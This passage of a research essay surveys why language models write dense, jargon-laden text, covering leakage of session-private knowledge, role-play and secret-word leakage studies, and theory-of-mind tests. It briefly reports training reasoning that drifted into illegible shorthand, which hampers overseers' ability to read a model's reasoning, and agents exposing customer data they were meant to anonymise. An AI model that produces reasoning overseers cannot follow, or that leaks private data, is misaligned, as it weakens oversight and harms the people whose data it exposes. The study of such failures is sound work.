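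In all three settings, text from almost all of the nine larger models had more unattested word pairs and higher perplexity than its round-trip translation. The pattern was largely the same for nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" became more common after translation, so the models seem to tend to leave out "that" when it is optional. In chat and coding, the models also stacked more nouns and put related words further apart.

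Clark and colleagues also report that all nine larger models used more lifeless subjects and rare word sequences than people did. Most of the models also put related words further apart, stacked more nouns and used more relative clauses without "that" in conversation. The finding about lifeless subjects and rare word sequences comes only from the essays, because for chat and coding nobody counted lifeless subjects in the human texts, and those texts were the standard for which word sequences were rare. The human essay writers were school students, and experienced adult writers might use more unusual word combinations.

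The three Olmo models come from different stages of training. The base model has learned only to predict text, the instruct model has had post-training to follow instructions, and the Think model has learned to reason before it answers. The excess of rare word sequences was small or absent in the base model, larger in the instruct model and largest in the Think model, where it was as large as in the most capable models. Olmo 3 is a small model, so a model doesn't need to be large to write this way. Post-training is a more likely cause, and the paper's second experiment tests one possible part of it, a penalty on length. The evidence from Olmo is limited, though, because the base model wrote only essays, and a software quirk gave the Think model different standing instructions from the others.

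A newer model can also write more plainly than the one before it. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap.

The experiment counted features linked to difficulty, but it had no human readers, so it didn't test whether anyone misunderstood the text or read it more slowly. Some of the features are harmless in context. For example, few people would have trouble understanding "the job you hate". The study also covered only English, ten chat topics and five software projects.

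The measurements are also an imperfect guide to undefined terms. A long report that explains "ghost-row gate" once and then uses it 20 times would probably score worse than one that uses it once without an explanation, although the first is easier to understand. A report that calls one thing "duplicate orders", "refund copies" and "phantom entries" might not get an unusual score at all. The experiment shows that recent models favour compressed and unusual wording, but it can't show how often they use words that readers can't interpret.

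### Jargon that builds up over a long task

Several of the effects were smaller in the essays than in chat and coding. Clark and colleagues suggest this is because an essay takes a single prompt, while models may compress their writing more in a long exchange. But persuasive essays also differ from discussions of software bugs in subject and form, which could explain the smaller effects. Comparing early and late replies within the same conversations would be a better test of whether jargon builds up.

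According to Blockchain.News' *Claude agents develop dialect in long tasks* (2026), Mollick found that the jargon intensifies over time when several Fable agents work together, and advised users to insist on plain English in a post on 10 June 2026. A post on slhck.info also describes more of the compressed style after Claude has spent a long time reasoning or using tools, but calls it very common in first replies too. So a long session may make the problem worse, but it also occurs without one.

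Agents can also pick up labels from one another. In AI Village, a project in which AI agents work together in shared chat rooms, the organisation AI Digest counted the terms that each agent coined. Mowshowitz reports that Fable coined by far the most in its room and that other agents adopted 73% of its terms. The labels may have been useful to those agents, who were in the room when each one first appeared, but a person who reads the result a week later did not see them introduced.

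The most extreme jargon appears in reasoning that a model doesn't address to anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a review of several hundred thousand training transcripts. Older Claude models summarised the transcripts and researchers examined the results. In a few training tasks, when the model worked for a long time, its reasoning filled with invented jargon, strange punctuation and emojis.

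The worst case was a card puzzle. Near the end of training, the model started the puzzle in ordinary language, but in most attempts with long reasoning its notes gradually became incomprehensible. One fragment reads "2♣-celled-+-9♥-celled-simultaneously-UNAVOIDABLE-in-t8-dig". It seems to mean that the two of clubs and the nine of hearts will both have to occupy spare places, or cells, while the model clears the eighth column. The model turned the noun "cell" into a verb and coined the label "t8-dig".

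A reader who knows the puzzle can decode some of this, so it looks more like shorthand than a new language. In *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, Doug Belshaw similarly calls it more compression than language.

Shorthand in private notes harms readers only if it gets into the finished text. Anthropic found that the model typically switched back to more normal language shortly before it used a tool or answered a person. According to the system card, its reasoning was only somewhat denser overall than that of earlier models, though on rare occasions passages were almost completely illegible. But people who tried the model before its release reported that its writing was dense and hard to follow in places, and that it volunteered less explanation of its work. Anthropic notes that none of the feedback was entirely new compared with earlier models.

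Besiroglu asked Fable why it wrote phrases like "slim-scan fix". It answered that it invents codenames while reasoning and then doesn't realise that they mean nothing to the reader. This fits the card-puzzle notes, but it is weak evidence, because a model can explain its own behaviour plausibly without any insight into it. Stronger evidence would come from searching the hidden reasoning for labels that appear in final messages, and checking whether the model had ever explained them to the user.

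## Letting the model's private knowledge into the text

An agent can define every term, supply all the context and still write a poor message by including material that the reader has no access to or no use for. The agent in the shop example did this when it told the owner that it had ruled out time zones.

This is epistemic leakage ("epistemic" means "related to knowledge"), in which information available only to the model shapes the text. You can find it by imagining a writer who knows as much about the sales report but has no memory of the session. That writer would mention the refunded orders, because they explain the number, but would have no reason to mention time zones.

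Private knowledge that leaks into the text is usually true, so fact-checking doesn't catch it. A check for missing explanations doesn't catch it either, because the problem is extra material.

### Related terms

The phrase "epistemic leakage" has no settled definition, and other writers don't seem to use it for this fault. *Non-Leaking Concurrent Objects* (2026) has similar wording but a different subject. It uses epistemic logic, a formal logic of who knows what, to define when processes that share data can learn about each other's operations.

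The nearest established term is "semantic leakage", which Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* for irrelevant information in a prompt that turns up in the answer. They measured it in 13 models. *Why and how AI chatbots are leaking our own information*, by Beeker, gives an example in which the prompt said that a man likes yellow and left his job blank, and GPT-4o made him a school bus driver. The user who wrote that prompt can trace the school bus back to it, but the owner of the shop can't tell where a remark about time zones came from.

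*Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowledge leakage" for a fault in simulated surveys. A model plays a respondent who has never heard of a product, but the model's own knowledge of it affects the answer.

### What it looks like in documents

The most recognisable form is a correction of something the reader never saw. Suppose a user and a model are editing an analysis together, and the user spots a mistake in a calculation. The model fixes it, writes that the result is "10, not 5", and explains the error in the old calculation. Readers of the finished analysis never saw the 5, but "not 5" suggests that somebody believed it, so they may wonder whether they missed an earlier version or whether another source gives that figure.

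A whole report can go wrong in the same way. A reviewer corrects version 1 and asks for version 2, and the model writes version 2 for somebody who has version 1 open beside it. Findings carry labels such as "Revised" or "Retracted", a heading announces that the cause "was misstated", and a table of changes comes before the findings themselves. Someone reading the report for the first time has to reconstruct the old claims from the corrections before they can work out the new ones. A heading such as "The report counted refunded orders twice" would have told them directly. (Training on code edits may encourage this habit.)

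Other cases are almost invisible. In a real example, a model updated a docstring, the description that programmers put at the head of a piece of code. The old docstring warned that only the first step of the program worked so far. The new one reads "All 8 steps run end-to-end". A newcomer will understand this sentence but may wonder why anybody would expect some of the steps not to run, because the warning it responds to is gone. The harm is slight, since the reader loses only a line that could have described the steps. But leakage like this is hard to count, because a person who grades finished documents without their history would probably not notice it.

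Models also leave remarks about their work in code comments, which are notes for whoever reads the code next. In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison quoted the standing instructions of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which tell the model never to talk to the user or describe its changes through comments. nilenso's *Weird system prompt artefacts* (2026) takes this as a sign that the developers had seen the model do so. This is a plausible guess based on the wording of one rule. A comment such as "now skips refund copies, as you asked" makes sense on the day of the request but can confuse someone who reads the code years later.

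Finally, a model can narrate its own deliberation. tropes.fyi's *Reasoning leak* describes texts in which the model keeps commenting on what it is doing or about to do. Its examples include "I want to be exact about my own role here" and an announcement that a check "has come back negative", where the reader needed only the result. The site treats such sentences as leftovers from the model's reasoning. Some probably are, but a model could also have picked up "I want to be exact" as a turn of phrase. The announcement about the check is a clearer case of leftover reasoning because it reports a particular event in the session.

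### When "940, not 990" is the right thing to write

Mentioning an old version is sometimes appropriate. The agent's fix changed the shop's monthly total from 990 to 940, and a commit message could well say "940, not 990", because a commit message records a change. A programmer who later compares two printouts of the sales report will want to know why they differ.

Now suppose the agent writes a manual for the sales report and uses the same month as its worked example. "The total is 940, not 990" is still true, but it doesn't belong there, because a manual describes how things are and its readers aren't thinking of 990.

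*Lore* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour. Code shows what exists, tests specify what should be true, and the commit history should record why changes were made. By that standard, "940, not 990" isn't enough even in a commit message, which should also give the reason for the change.

What decides the matter is which earlier version, if any, the reader can compare the text with:

| Text | What the reader already knows | Does "not 990" belong? |
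|---|---|---|
| Reply to the owner | The report that showed 990 | Yes |
| Commit message | The code that produced 990, or can look it up | Yes |
| Corrected report for people who have the old one | The old report | Yes, in a note on corrections |
| The same report for a new accountant | Nothing earlier | No |
| Manual | Nothing earlier | No |

Even a commit message can leak private knowledge if it describes a change from a version the reader never saw. Suppose the agent first wrote code that deleted the extra copies, then changed it to skip them. The message "Skip the copies instead of deleting them" compares the final code with a draft that never entered the project's history. A colleague will look for the deletion in the previous version and not find it.

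Whether to mention dead ends is harder to judge. The owner has no use for "timezone drift ruled out", but a programmer who investigates another wrong total next year might suspect time zones too. By the earlier rule, a sentence is worth including when $pL > c$. If this one takes five seconds to read and repeating the check takes an hour, it belongs in the commit message as long as more than one reader in 720 would otherwise repeat the check. The same rule excludes it from an explanation for the owner, who would almost certainly never repeat the check.

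A manual may also mention a wrong figure that readers could arrive at themselves. For example, it could include the warning "If you add up the order records yourself, you'll get a higher total, because each refund creates a second copy." This is useful because readers might make that mistake, whereas "not 990" refers to a mistake that is already in the past.

### Characters who repeat what they couldn't hear

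No one seems to have published counts of these faults in documents. The best controlled evidence comes from role-play, where an experimenter can decide exactly what a character has perceived.

Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, describes a game character who knows no Spanish and overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. A language model speaks for the character, and the game's software gives it the whole scene, including the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows. The model understands Spanish, but it should answer as somebody who doesn't.

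A character who says "warehouse" might just have guessed. Zhang therefore wrote 480 scenes and gave each one a twin that was identical except for the hidden fact, which names an object and a place. A reply scores 1 for using its own scene's fact, and loses 1 for using the twin's:

$$\text{net use}=\text{share of replies using their own fact}-\text{share using the twin's fact}$$

Suppose the twin puts the object in the basement, and a model ignores what it has read and always says "basement". It scores 1 in the twin and −1 in the original, which averages to zero. A model that always repeats the hidden fact scores 1 in both, for an average of 100 percentage points. So guessing cancels out over the pair, and the remaining score depends on the hidden fact.

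Zhang first tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with at most 40 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Net use was 67 points when the speech was in a language the character didn't know, and 72 points when it was in English but marked in the scene as inaudible to the character. One model, Gemma-4-31B, had a character sum up inaudible speech as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

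Hidden content leaked even when the companion didn't ask about it. Net use was 82 points when the companion asked what the others had said, and 50 when the companion only asked what to do next. In a further study, hidden actions and private messages also leaked, at 61 and 72 points respectively. The hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models had to choose between two places to search, moving the hidden object from one to the other shifted their choices by 49 to 63 points.

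Most of the models read the scene correctly. Zhang asked them separately whether the character could understand the speech, and ten of the 11 answered correctly for at least 87% of the foreign-language scenes. Net use on only the scenes they got right was 68 points, no lower than overall. Misreading matters more for inaudible speech, where two models gave the right answer for only 34% and 54% of scenes.

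Lee and colleagues found a related mismatch with knowledge that comes from training. They had two models play survey respondents and rate obscure real products and organisations, each paired with a made-up twin, such as "Psyllyer humb" for the fibre supplement psyllium husk. When told that the respondent had never heard of a real item, neither model had the respondent claim to know it in any of its 96 answers. But real items with a good record still got ratings 0.32 points higher than their twins on a seven-point scale. The difference is small, and they caution that a real name may also sound more convincing than an invented one.

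Household chemicals with a documented hazard scored 0.57 points below their twins, while brands with a bad record scored 0.63 points above theirs. A real-sounding name would presumably raise both scores, so the chemicals' lower scores suggest that the models' knowledge of the hazards affected their answers.

### Which models keep the boundary

Zhang also tested six proprietary models, and five of them rarely leaked. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 stayed at or below 1 point in every main condition, Claude Opus 5.5 at or below 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at or below 9. In matching scenes where the character could hear or understand the speech, these models used it in about 99% of replies, so they weren't avoiding leaks simply by ignoring the speech. The exception, Claude Sonnet 5.5, reached 26 points when the speech was in a foreign language, but only 3 when it reasoned at length before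 answering.

So a model can learn to keep such a boundary. But in several models, success depended on incidental details of the input. Gemma-4-31B leaked no unheard speech in one format, but when Zhang changed only the layout of the scene data, its net use rose to 62 points, and to 96 in a repeat with new scenes. Layout mattered much less for Qwen3.8-27B, but a different description of the character raised its net use from 9 to 68. Combining four such changes raised net use from 0 to 21 points in Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.5 to 13 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The other four proprietary models stayed at or below 1.

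In a part of the study that bears directly on documents, Zhang had the open-weight models write the character's line as the author of the scene instead of speaking as the character. Net use was 76 and 81 points for the two kinds of speech, only 6 points lower than in role-play, so the leak doesn't come from playing a part. Zhang suggests that it comes from fiction, in which authors routinely translate foreign speech for the reader and report what the characters failed to notice. A model that continues the scene as a novelist would is writing from everything it has read. The results fit this explanation but don't test it, because Zhang didn't examine the models' training or internal workings.

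### What stopped the leak

Letting the models think before they answered made little difference. Across seven open-weight models, net use didn't change for foreign speech and fell by 8.5 points for unheard speech, almost entirely because of one model, Qwen3.8-27B. GLM-4.7-Flash leaked more foreign speech with thinking (89 points) than without (63). In one case, its reasoning included the fact that the character didn't understand the language, but its reply still gave the location of the wallet the speakers had been gossiping about.

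The models did better when they first had to list only what the character could perceive and understand, and then answer from that list. This cut net use by 65% on average, with hardly any loss of content that the character was entitled to use. But it worked only if the list left out the hidden facts. Four models wrote such lists and leaked almost nothing afterwards, while GLM-4.7-Flash put the hidden facts into 91% of its lists for foreign speech.

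Zhang also compared several methods on six open-weight models. In the most effective one, ordinary software rewrote the scene from the character's point of view before the model saw it. A hidden action became "Alex appears to put something away", for example. These are the net-use scores, in percentage points:

| What the model received | Unheard speech | Unknown language | Hidden action | Private message |
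|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole scene, with access marked | 57 | 31 | 46 | 57 |
| The same, plus a written rule | 34 | 32 | 27 | 31 |
| A version it had filtered itself | 48 | 2 | 22 | 5 |
| A version that software had filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models' own filtering seems to work well for foreign speech and private messages, but it also removed things the character was allowed to know, and use of permitted private messages fell from 94% to 53%. The software's filter reduced the use of permitted information by no more than a few points, though it depends on an accurate record of what each character can perceive. Deleting the whole hidden event also stopped the leak, but characters then usually failed to mention the part they could have seen, such as Alex putting something away.

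### Secret words in stories

Private knowledge can also affect a text without appearing in it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write a short story without mentioning or hinting at it. A guesser, by default the same model, then saw two stories written with different secrets and had to choose the one that matched a given word. Random guessing would be right half the time.

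No story contained its secret word, but the guesser chose correctly in 79% of cases for Llama 4, the highest rate, and in 78% for Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. Given 20 attempts to name the word outright, Opus succeeded with 14 of its 30 stories.

Holtzman and West also gave the models a stricter instruction, to avoid any theme or image connected with the word. The guesser then did worse than chance for six of the seven models, and was right only 25% of the time with Opus. In one story that Opus wrote to hide "patience", a man hurls plates and drives at over 90 miles an hour. A guesser who looks for the more patient of two stories will pick the other one. The secret still affected the story, and anyone who knew about the reversal could get most of the information back by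 choosing the opposite of what the guesser chose. The stricter instruction did make the word much harder to name, which guessers managed in 2 of 210 attempts instead of 45.

Larger models leaked more. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable leakage, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. Gemma 3 models scored 59% at 4 billion and 83 to 84% at 12 and 27 billion. If the small models were also reading their own stories, some of this rise may come from better guessing. Zhang used a fixed set of rules for scoring and saw a similar increase among small models, from 14 points for a Qwen3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters to 83 for one with 9 billion. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the best proprietary models in Zhang's study hardly leaked.

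When the models wrote short jokes, the guesser's accuracy ranged from 46% to 55%, about what chance would produce. This was because the jokes varied too little, not because the models had become better at keeping secrets. Opus told the same joke, about scientists who don't trust atoms, for 11 of the 15 secret words. A secret seems to affect the writing when the task leaves many choices open, such as the setting of a story or the job of its hero.

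### From stories to documentation

In both experiments, the model was told what to keep back. Zhang's scenes marked what the character couldn't perceive, and Holtzman and West told their models to hide a word. The author of a document is seldom told what its readers don't know. Nothing in an agent's session indicates that the owner hasn't heard about the time zones, or that the readers of a manual will never see the figure 990.

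GPT-6 Sol's good results show that it can withhold a fact that its input marks as hidden, but not that it would leave out an old figure that nothing marks. They do make it less likely that the strongest models are unable to avoid using whatever is in front of them. If these models still write "10, not 5" for a reader who never saw the 5, they may not work out what the reader lacks, or they may not treat it as a reason to leave something out.

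Holtzman and West also ran a version without secrecy, in which the prompt said only "Your word is" and then the word. Four of the five models they tested this way leaked in 97 to 100% of cases, and Opus in 78%. These rates don't establish that models leak most when nobody tells them to hold back, as in documentation, because a model that is given a word and asked for a story could reasonably take the word as the topic. The model would then be following the prompt, so its story is little evidence of what a model does with an abandoned theory about time zones.

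How much a model leaks also depends on the kind of text. When Holtzman and West asked for five-paragraph essays on a topic of the model's choice, only Llama 4 leaked clearly, at 71%, and the other four models were near chance. A manual for a sales report leaves the model even less choice than an essay, since the topic is fixed. Even if its wording carried a faint trace of time zones, readers wouldn't notice. An explicit mention would confuse them, but the models in the secret-word experiment always avoided that.

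Two studies come closer to everyday work. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary outputs carry traces of a secret even when the model correctly refuses to reveal it, and that facts from a user's stored memories can be inferred from routine tasks. This extends the finding beyond stories, although a trace that an attacker can detect may be far too faint to confuse a reader. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents prepared a public summary from internal progress reports and support tickets. They generally performed well but sometimes exposed customer information they should have anonymised. In those runs, the agents had recognised certain risks but didn't reliably keep the material out of the final text. This leak was explicit and occurred in a kind of document people actually write. Customer data is sensitive, though,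 so a model has a reason to withhold it that doesn't apply to a harmless old figure.

Zhang's most effective remedy applies only partly to an agent writing a manual. Software can safely hide everything a character hasn't perceived, because the character shouldn't use any of it. But a manual has to tell readers things they don't know, and hiding all of those from the agent would leave it nothing to write. One could still hide the old total and the abandoned theory by having a fresh model write the manual from the finished code and the reason for the duplicate orders, without the session that led to them. That model couldn't write "not 990" because it would never have seen the number.

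The twin design would carry over more easily. An experimenter could prepare two sessions that end with the same code, but in which the agent wrongly suspected time zones in one and rounding errors in the other, and then have the agent write the manual after each. If the manuals mention time zones more often after the first session and rounding more often after the second, the difference comes from the session, because everything the reader needs to know is the same.

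## Whether models can tell what a reader knows

An agent that writes "the second pass" to a shop owner who has never seen the program may be unable to work out what a reader knows. It may instead have this ability but not use it when it writes, or it may have too little information about this particular reader.

To tell these explanations apart, imagine pausing the agent just before it writes to the owner and trying three things:

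| What we try | If it can't work out what readers know | If it can, but doesn't apply it | If it lacks information about this reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the owner knows what "the second pass" is | Often wrong | Right | Can only guess |
| Remind it of its own answer, then let it write | Still unclear | Clearer | Still unclear |
| Tell it what the owner has seen, then let it write | Still unclear | Perhaps clearer | Clearer |

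The reminder is the most useful of the three tests because it adds no new information. Telling the model "the owner has never seen the code" both informs and reminds it, so a clearer message afterwards would fit two of the explanations.

### Predicting what Mary will do

Psychologists call the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want "theory of mind". Most tests of it in models use direct questions about what somebody believes. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) also tests whether models use the answer.

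Gu and colleagues tested models on 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model then answers three separate questions: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report them, and, told that she paid, whether that was reasonable. Language models wrote the stories, and the researchers kept only those that three human annotators all judged valid. Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

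These are the results for six of the 21 models:

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 36.5% | 7.6% | 29.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

GPT-5 almost always recognised that Mary doesn't know about the mould, yet it usually called her purchase unreasonable. A score far below 50% means a model leans towards the wrong answer, which here would be the right one if Mary knew. This looks like the curse of knowledge.

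Gu and colleagues also tried the reminder on three models, putting the first question and each model's own answer into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% for predicting behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% for judging it. So without the reminder, this model mostly failed to use information it already had. The reminder also raised GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B above 80% on predicting behaviour, but they judged it correctly only 42.2% and 25.8% of the time.

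General advice did much less. Telling the models to consider everyone's mental state changed no score by more than about six points. Asking them to think step by step helped more, but none reached 40% on judging behaviour. In one story, Emily is carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would keep away because the toolbox contains a snake, without considering that the neighbour couldn't know this.

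The high scores on the first question are less impressive than they look, because everyone in these stories is unaware of the key fact. The right answer is always "no", so a model that always says no would score 100%. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, scored 91.8%, while the larger Llama 3.2 3B scored only 62.1%. A tendency to answer "no" would explain the smaller model's higher score. The last question is also ambiguous, since "Was that reasonable?" could mean "Did it turn out well?" But Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently than models do, so the wording can't explain the whole gap.

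According to *DialToM* (2026), models tested on a benchmark called RecToM could also track what people think without using it to predict what they would do. In Zhang's role-play experiment, most of the open-weight models correctly stated what a character could perceive but then used information the character couldn't perceive. Five of the six proprietary models rarely made this mistake.

### Explaining to a child or a physicist

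Predicting what Mary will do is a different task from writing for her. *ELI-WHY* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested explanations for readers with different amounts of schooling. GPT-4 answered questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" three times, once each for adults whose education ended at elementary school, high school and graduate school. Human raters, who didn't know the intended level, then read explanations for 400 of these questions and said which level each explanation suited.

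About half of GPT-4's explanations matched their intended reader level, compared with the third expected from random guessing. Raters thought most of the explanations suited high-school readers. Passages that people picked from the web matched their intended level 79% of the time.

The people who picked these passages were the paper's own authors, although it describes them as lay people, and they covered only 40 questions. They looked for elementary explanations on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five and for graduate ones in research papers. A passage from a research paper may be easy to recognise as graduate-level by its style alone.

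A second study asked adults with these levels of education whether an explanation taught them something new that connected with what they already knew. On average, the web passages did so about 20% more often. For readers with a graduate degree in physics, GPT-4's graduate-level explanations met both conditions for only 19% of the questions.

The version tested, GPT-4-0613, dates from June 2023, so these figures are weak evidence about today's models. The design is still useful because GPT-4 was told the reader's level, which means a lack of information can't fully explain its misses. But "high school" is a very rough description of what someone knows about leaves.

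Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, put a similar task to newer models. Each model received 98 scientific questions with an expert's answer to each, and rewrote each answer for five audiences: a college student, a junior PhD student, a senior PhD student, a postdoctoral researcher and a senior researcher. In a second version the audiences ran from a child to an expert. One measure was jargon, defined as the share of words missing from a list of 3,000 familiar English words. The table shows how often jargon rose at all four steps from the simplest audience to the most advanced:

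| Model | College student to senior researcher | Child to expert |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 80% |

Panigrahi and August are too harsh when they conclude that models adjust complexity inconsistently and describe a score of 51% on a similar measure as close to chance. Five scores in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 times. Some neighboring readers, such as a postdoc and a senior researcher, also know much the same words. GPT-5.1 used more jargon for the senior researcher than for the postdoc in only 28% of cases, but more for a junior PhD student than for a college student in 95%. The study did not test human writers, so it cannot show whether people would do better.

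It also assumes that texts for experts should be longer, and the models nearly always made them longer. But a writer who relies on common ground might write less for an expert, who needs fewer explanations. None of these measures shows whether a reader understood the text.

### When the model knows too little about the reader

Panigrahi and August also interviewed 16 people, most of them researchers, who used GPT-5 mini to explore subjects they knew little about. With an ordinary chat window, 13 found that the answers varied in complexity, sometimes containing too much jargon or detail and sometimes too little. Seven ended up giving the model information it lacked by telling it what level they wanted. One felt that the model had misjudged how much they understood, and kept adjusting the prompt to correct it.

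Models can use information about a reader, at least when it concerns taste. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), models were told what a user likes. The study estimates that this user would prefer the resulting answer to an ordinary one 68% of the time, while a user with average tastes would prefer it only 49%, so the answers changed to suit a particular person. But links accounted for 42% of the gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and adding links for someone who likes them is much easier than working out which terms they don't know.

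A model can also estimate a reader's expertise from the wording of a question, as models do in *Clarify User Expertise* (2026). This might help in a chat, but a model writing a commit message has no question from the person who will read it six months later.

### Agreeing on names for baskets

In conversation, a partner's replies show what they have understood. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model learns from such replies. They used a version of the ordering task that produced "stair climber". Over four rounds, a director described 12 baskets to a matcher, who had 16 to choose from. The two could exchange as many text messages as they liked.

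Humans and GPT-5.2 each played both roles, making 89 pairs in four combinations. The human pairs became more accurate and used fewer words as they played, as people usually do in this task. One pair had settled on "scary rodent" as the name of a basket by the third round. On average, human pairs got about 80% of the baskets right in the first round and over 90% in the last, and used about 75 fewer words in each round than in the one before.

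Pairs of models began with higher accuracy, at 92%, but fell to 77%. They used about three times as many words as the human pairs in the first round and didn't use fewer in later rounds. A model matcher would repeat a whole description, such as "tall open cylindrical hamper-style basket with two small loop handles", where a person would type "got it".

Pairs of a human and a model had more trouble. When the model directed the human, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points a round, and the model kept adding new words to descriptions that had already worked. Some humans asked clarifying questions at first, then gave up. When the human directed, the pair needed far more words than two humans did, and accuracy didn't improve.

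Zeng and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 showed no sign of being able to build common ground. But the falling accuracy is weak evidence for this, because the model sometimes described the wrong basket or took the baskets in the wrong order. Losing track of the task in these ways would lower accuracy even if the model could tell exactly what its partner understood.

They had also switched off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. With reasoning on, pairs of models did better:

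| GPT-5.2's reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 92% | 90% | 84% | 77% |
| Low | 100% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| Medium | 92% | 92% | 100% | 92% |
| High | 92% | 92% | 83% | 100% |

Each setting with reasoning had at most two runs, and one basket is worth eight points, so the differences between these settings mean little. The steady decline did disappear, but the long, repetitive descriptions remained. These descriptions are the better evidence that the models weren't adjusting to what their partners already knew.

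Zeng and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with more mixed results. In a 2024 study by Hua and Artzi, models could often interpret labels that got shorter over time, but were less able to shorten their own. Jones and colleagues (2026) ran 50 rounds of a task in which the partners couldn't talk back but learned after each round whether the matcher had chosen correctly. Pairs of models became more accurate and more consistent in their wording, while human-model pairs did poorly.

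One model described a basket at length to a partner who already knew it, and another wrote "slim-scan fix" to a reader who had never heard of it. Both would happen if the wording depended on something other than what the reader knows. But the models had different instructions, so the two failures may have different causes.

### Looking inside the model

A model may have information that doesn't affect its behaviour, so researchers look for it in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether a user went to college.

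*What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 workshop paper by Chen, Wu and colleagues, reports that several open-weight chatbots contain a "User Model" that covers the user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. In an earlier study by Chen's group, probes on Llama-2-Chat predicted these attributes with 94 to 98% accuracy.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of that accuracy was available from the text alone. A simple classifier that counted words and letter sequences, with no access to the language model, identified the user's education in 97% of cases, against 96% for the probe. The conversations made this easy, because language models had written them to display the attribute. Garg suggests measuring how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe recovers:

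$$\text{share recovered}=\frac{\text{probe accuracy}-\text{text-only accuracy}}{1-\text{text-only accuracy}}$$

One probe detected whether statements were true, even on a subject it hadn't been trained on. It scored 0.97, while the text-only classifier scored 0.49. The probe therefore recovered 0.94 of the possible improvement over the classifier, which is good evidence that the model represents something the wording doesn't reveal. For education, the share recovered is slightly negative, but there was so little room for improvement that the number means almost nothing. Garg concludes that these accuracies neither establish nor rule out a model of the user.

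Chen and colleagues also have evidence that this criticism doesn't apply to. When they changed the activations linked to a user attribute, the style and content of the answers changed too. This suggests that these chatbots use some estimate of who they are talking to. But a writer needs to know more than a reader's education, because a reader with a doctorate is no more likely than anyone else to know what "ghost rows" are.

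It matters more whether a model can track who has seen what. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines how three open-weight models do this in very short stories. For example, Bob fills one container with coffee and Carla fills another with beer. In some versions, Bob can see Carla but she can't see him. The model then has to say what one of them believes a container holds.

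As the model reads the story, it marks each character, container and drink as first or second in order, and stores the character's and container's marks with the drink's. When a question mentions Bob and a container, the model uses their marks to look back and find the right drink. If the story says that Bob can see Carla, another mark lets the model include what she did in its answer about him.

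Prakash and colleagues tested this account by copying activations from one story into another. If the account is right, copying the activations that point to a drink's position should make the model name whichever drink is in that position in the new story, and it did. They studied only 80 stories that the model had answered correctly, so the account covers only cases where the tracking succeeds.

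In this account, the model works out the answer when someone asks the question. That would explain why Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved so much after a reminder. It may also explain why an agent that could say what the owner has seen doesn't take this into account when writing a closing message, since the task doesn't include that question. But no one has shown that the same process operates in a long agent session, and the stories never required the model to write anything for Bob.

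### Which explanation fits which models

Older and smaller models may write hard-to-follow explanations because they can't tell what a reader knows. GPT-3.5, for example, did worse than chance when asked what the people in the stories knew.

The evidence suggests that strong models from 2024 and 2025, and many open-weight models since, can tell what someone knows but don't apply that knowledge. They usually answer correctly when asked, and a reminder removes most of the errors for some of them. This evidence comes from stories and role-play, so we can only infer that the same is true when models write documents.

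The strongest models of late 2026 are harder to judge, because most of those in Zhang's study did act on what a character could perceive. A lack of information about the reader may well explain why a chat reply to a stranger is pitched at the wrong level. But it doesn't explain why a manual mentions a draft that no reader has seen, or why a closing message uses a label from hidden reasoning. The model can tell that the reader saw neither the draft nor the reasoning, so the most likely explanation is again that it doesn't apply what it could work out.

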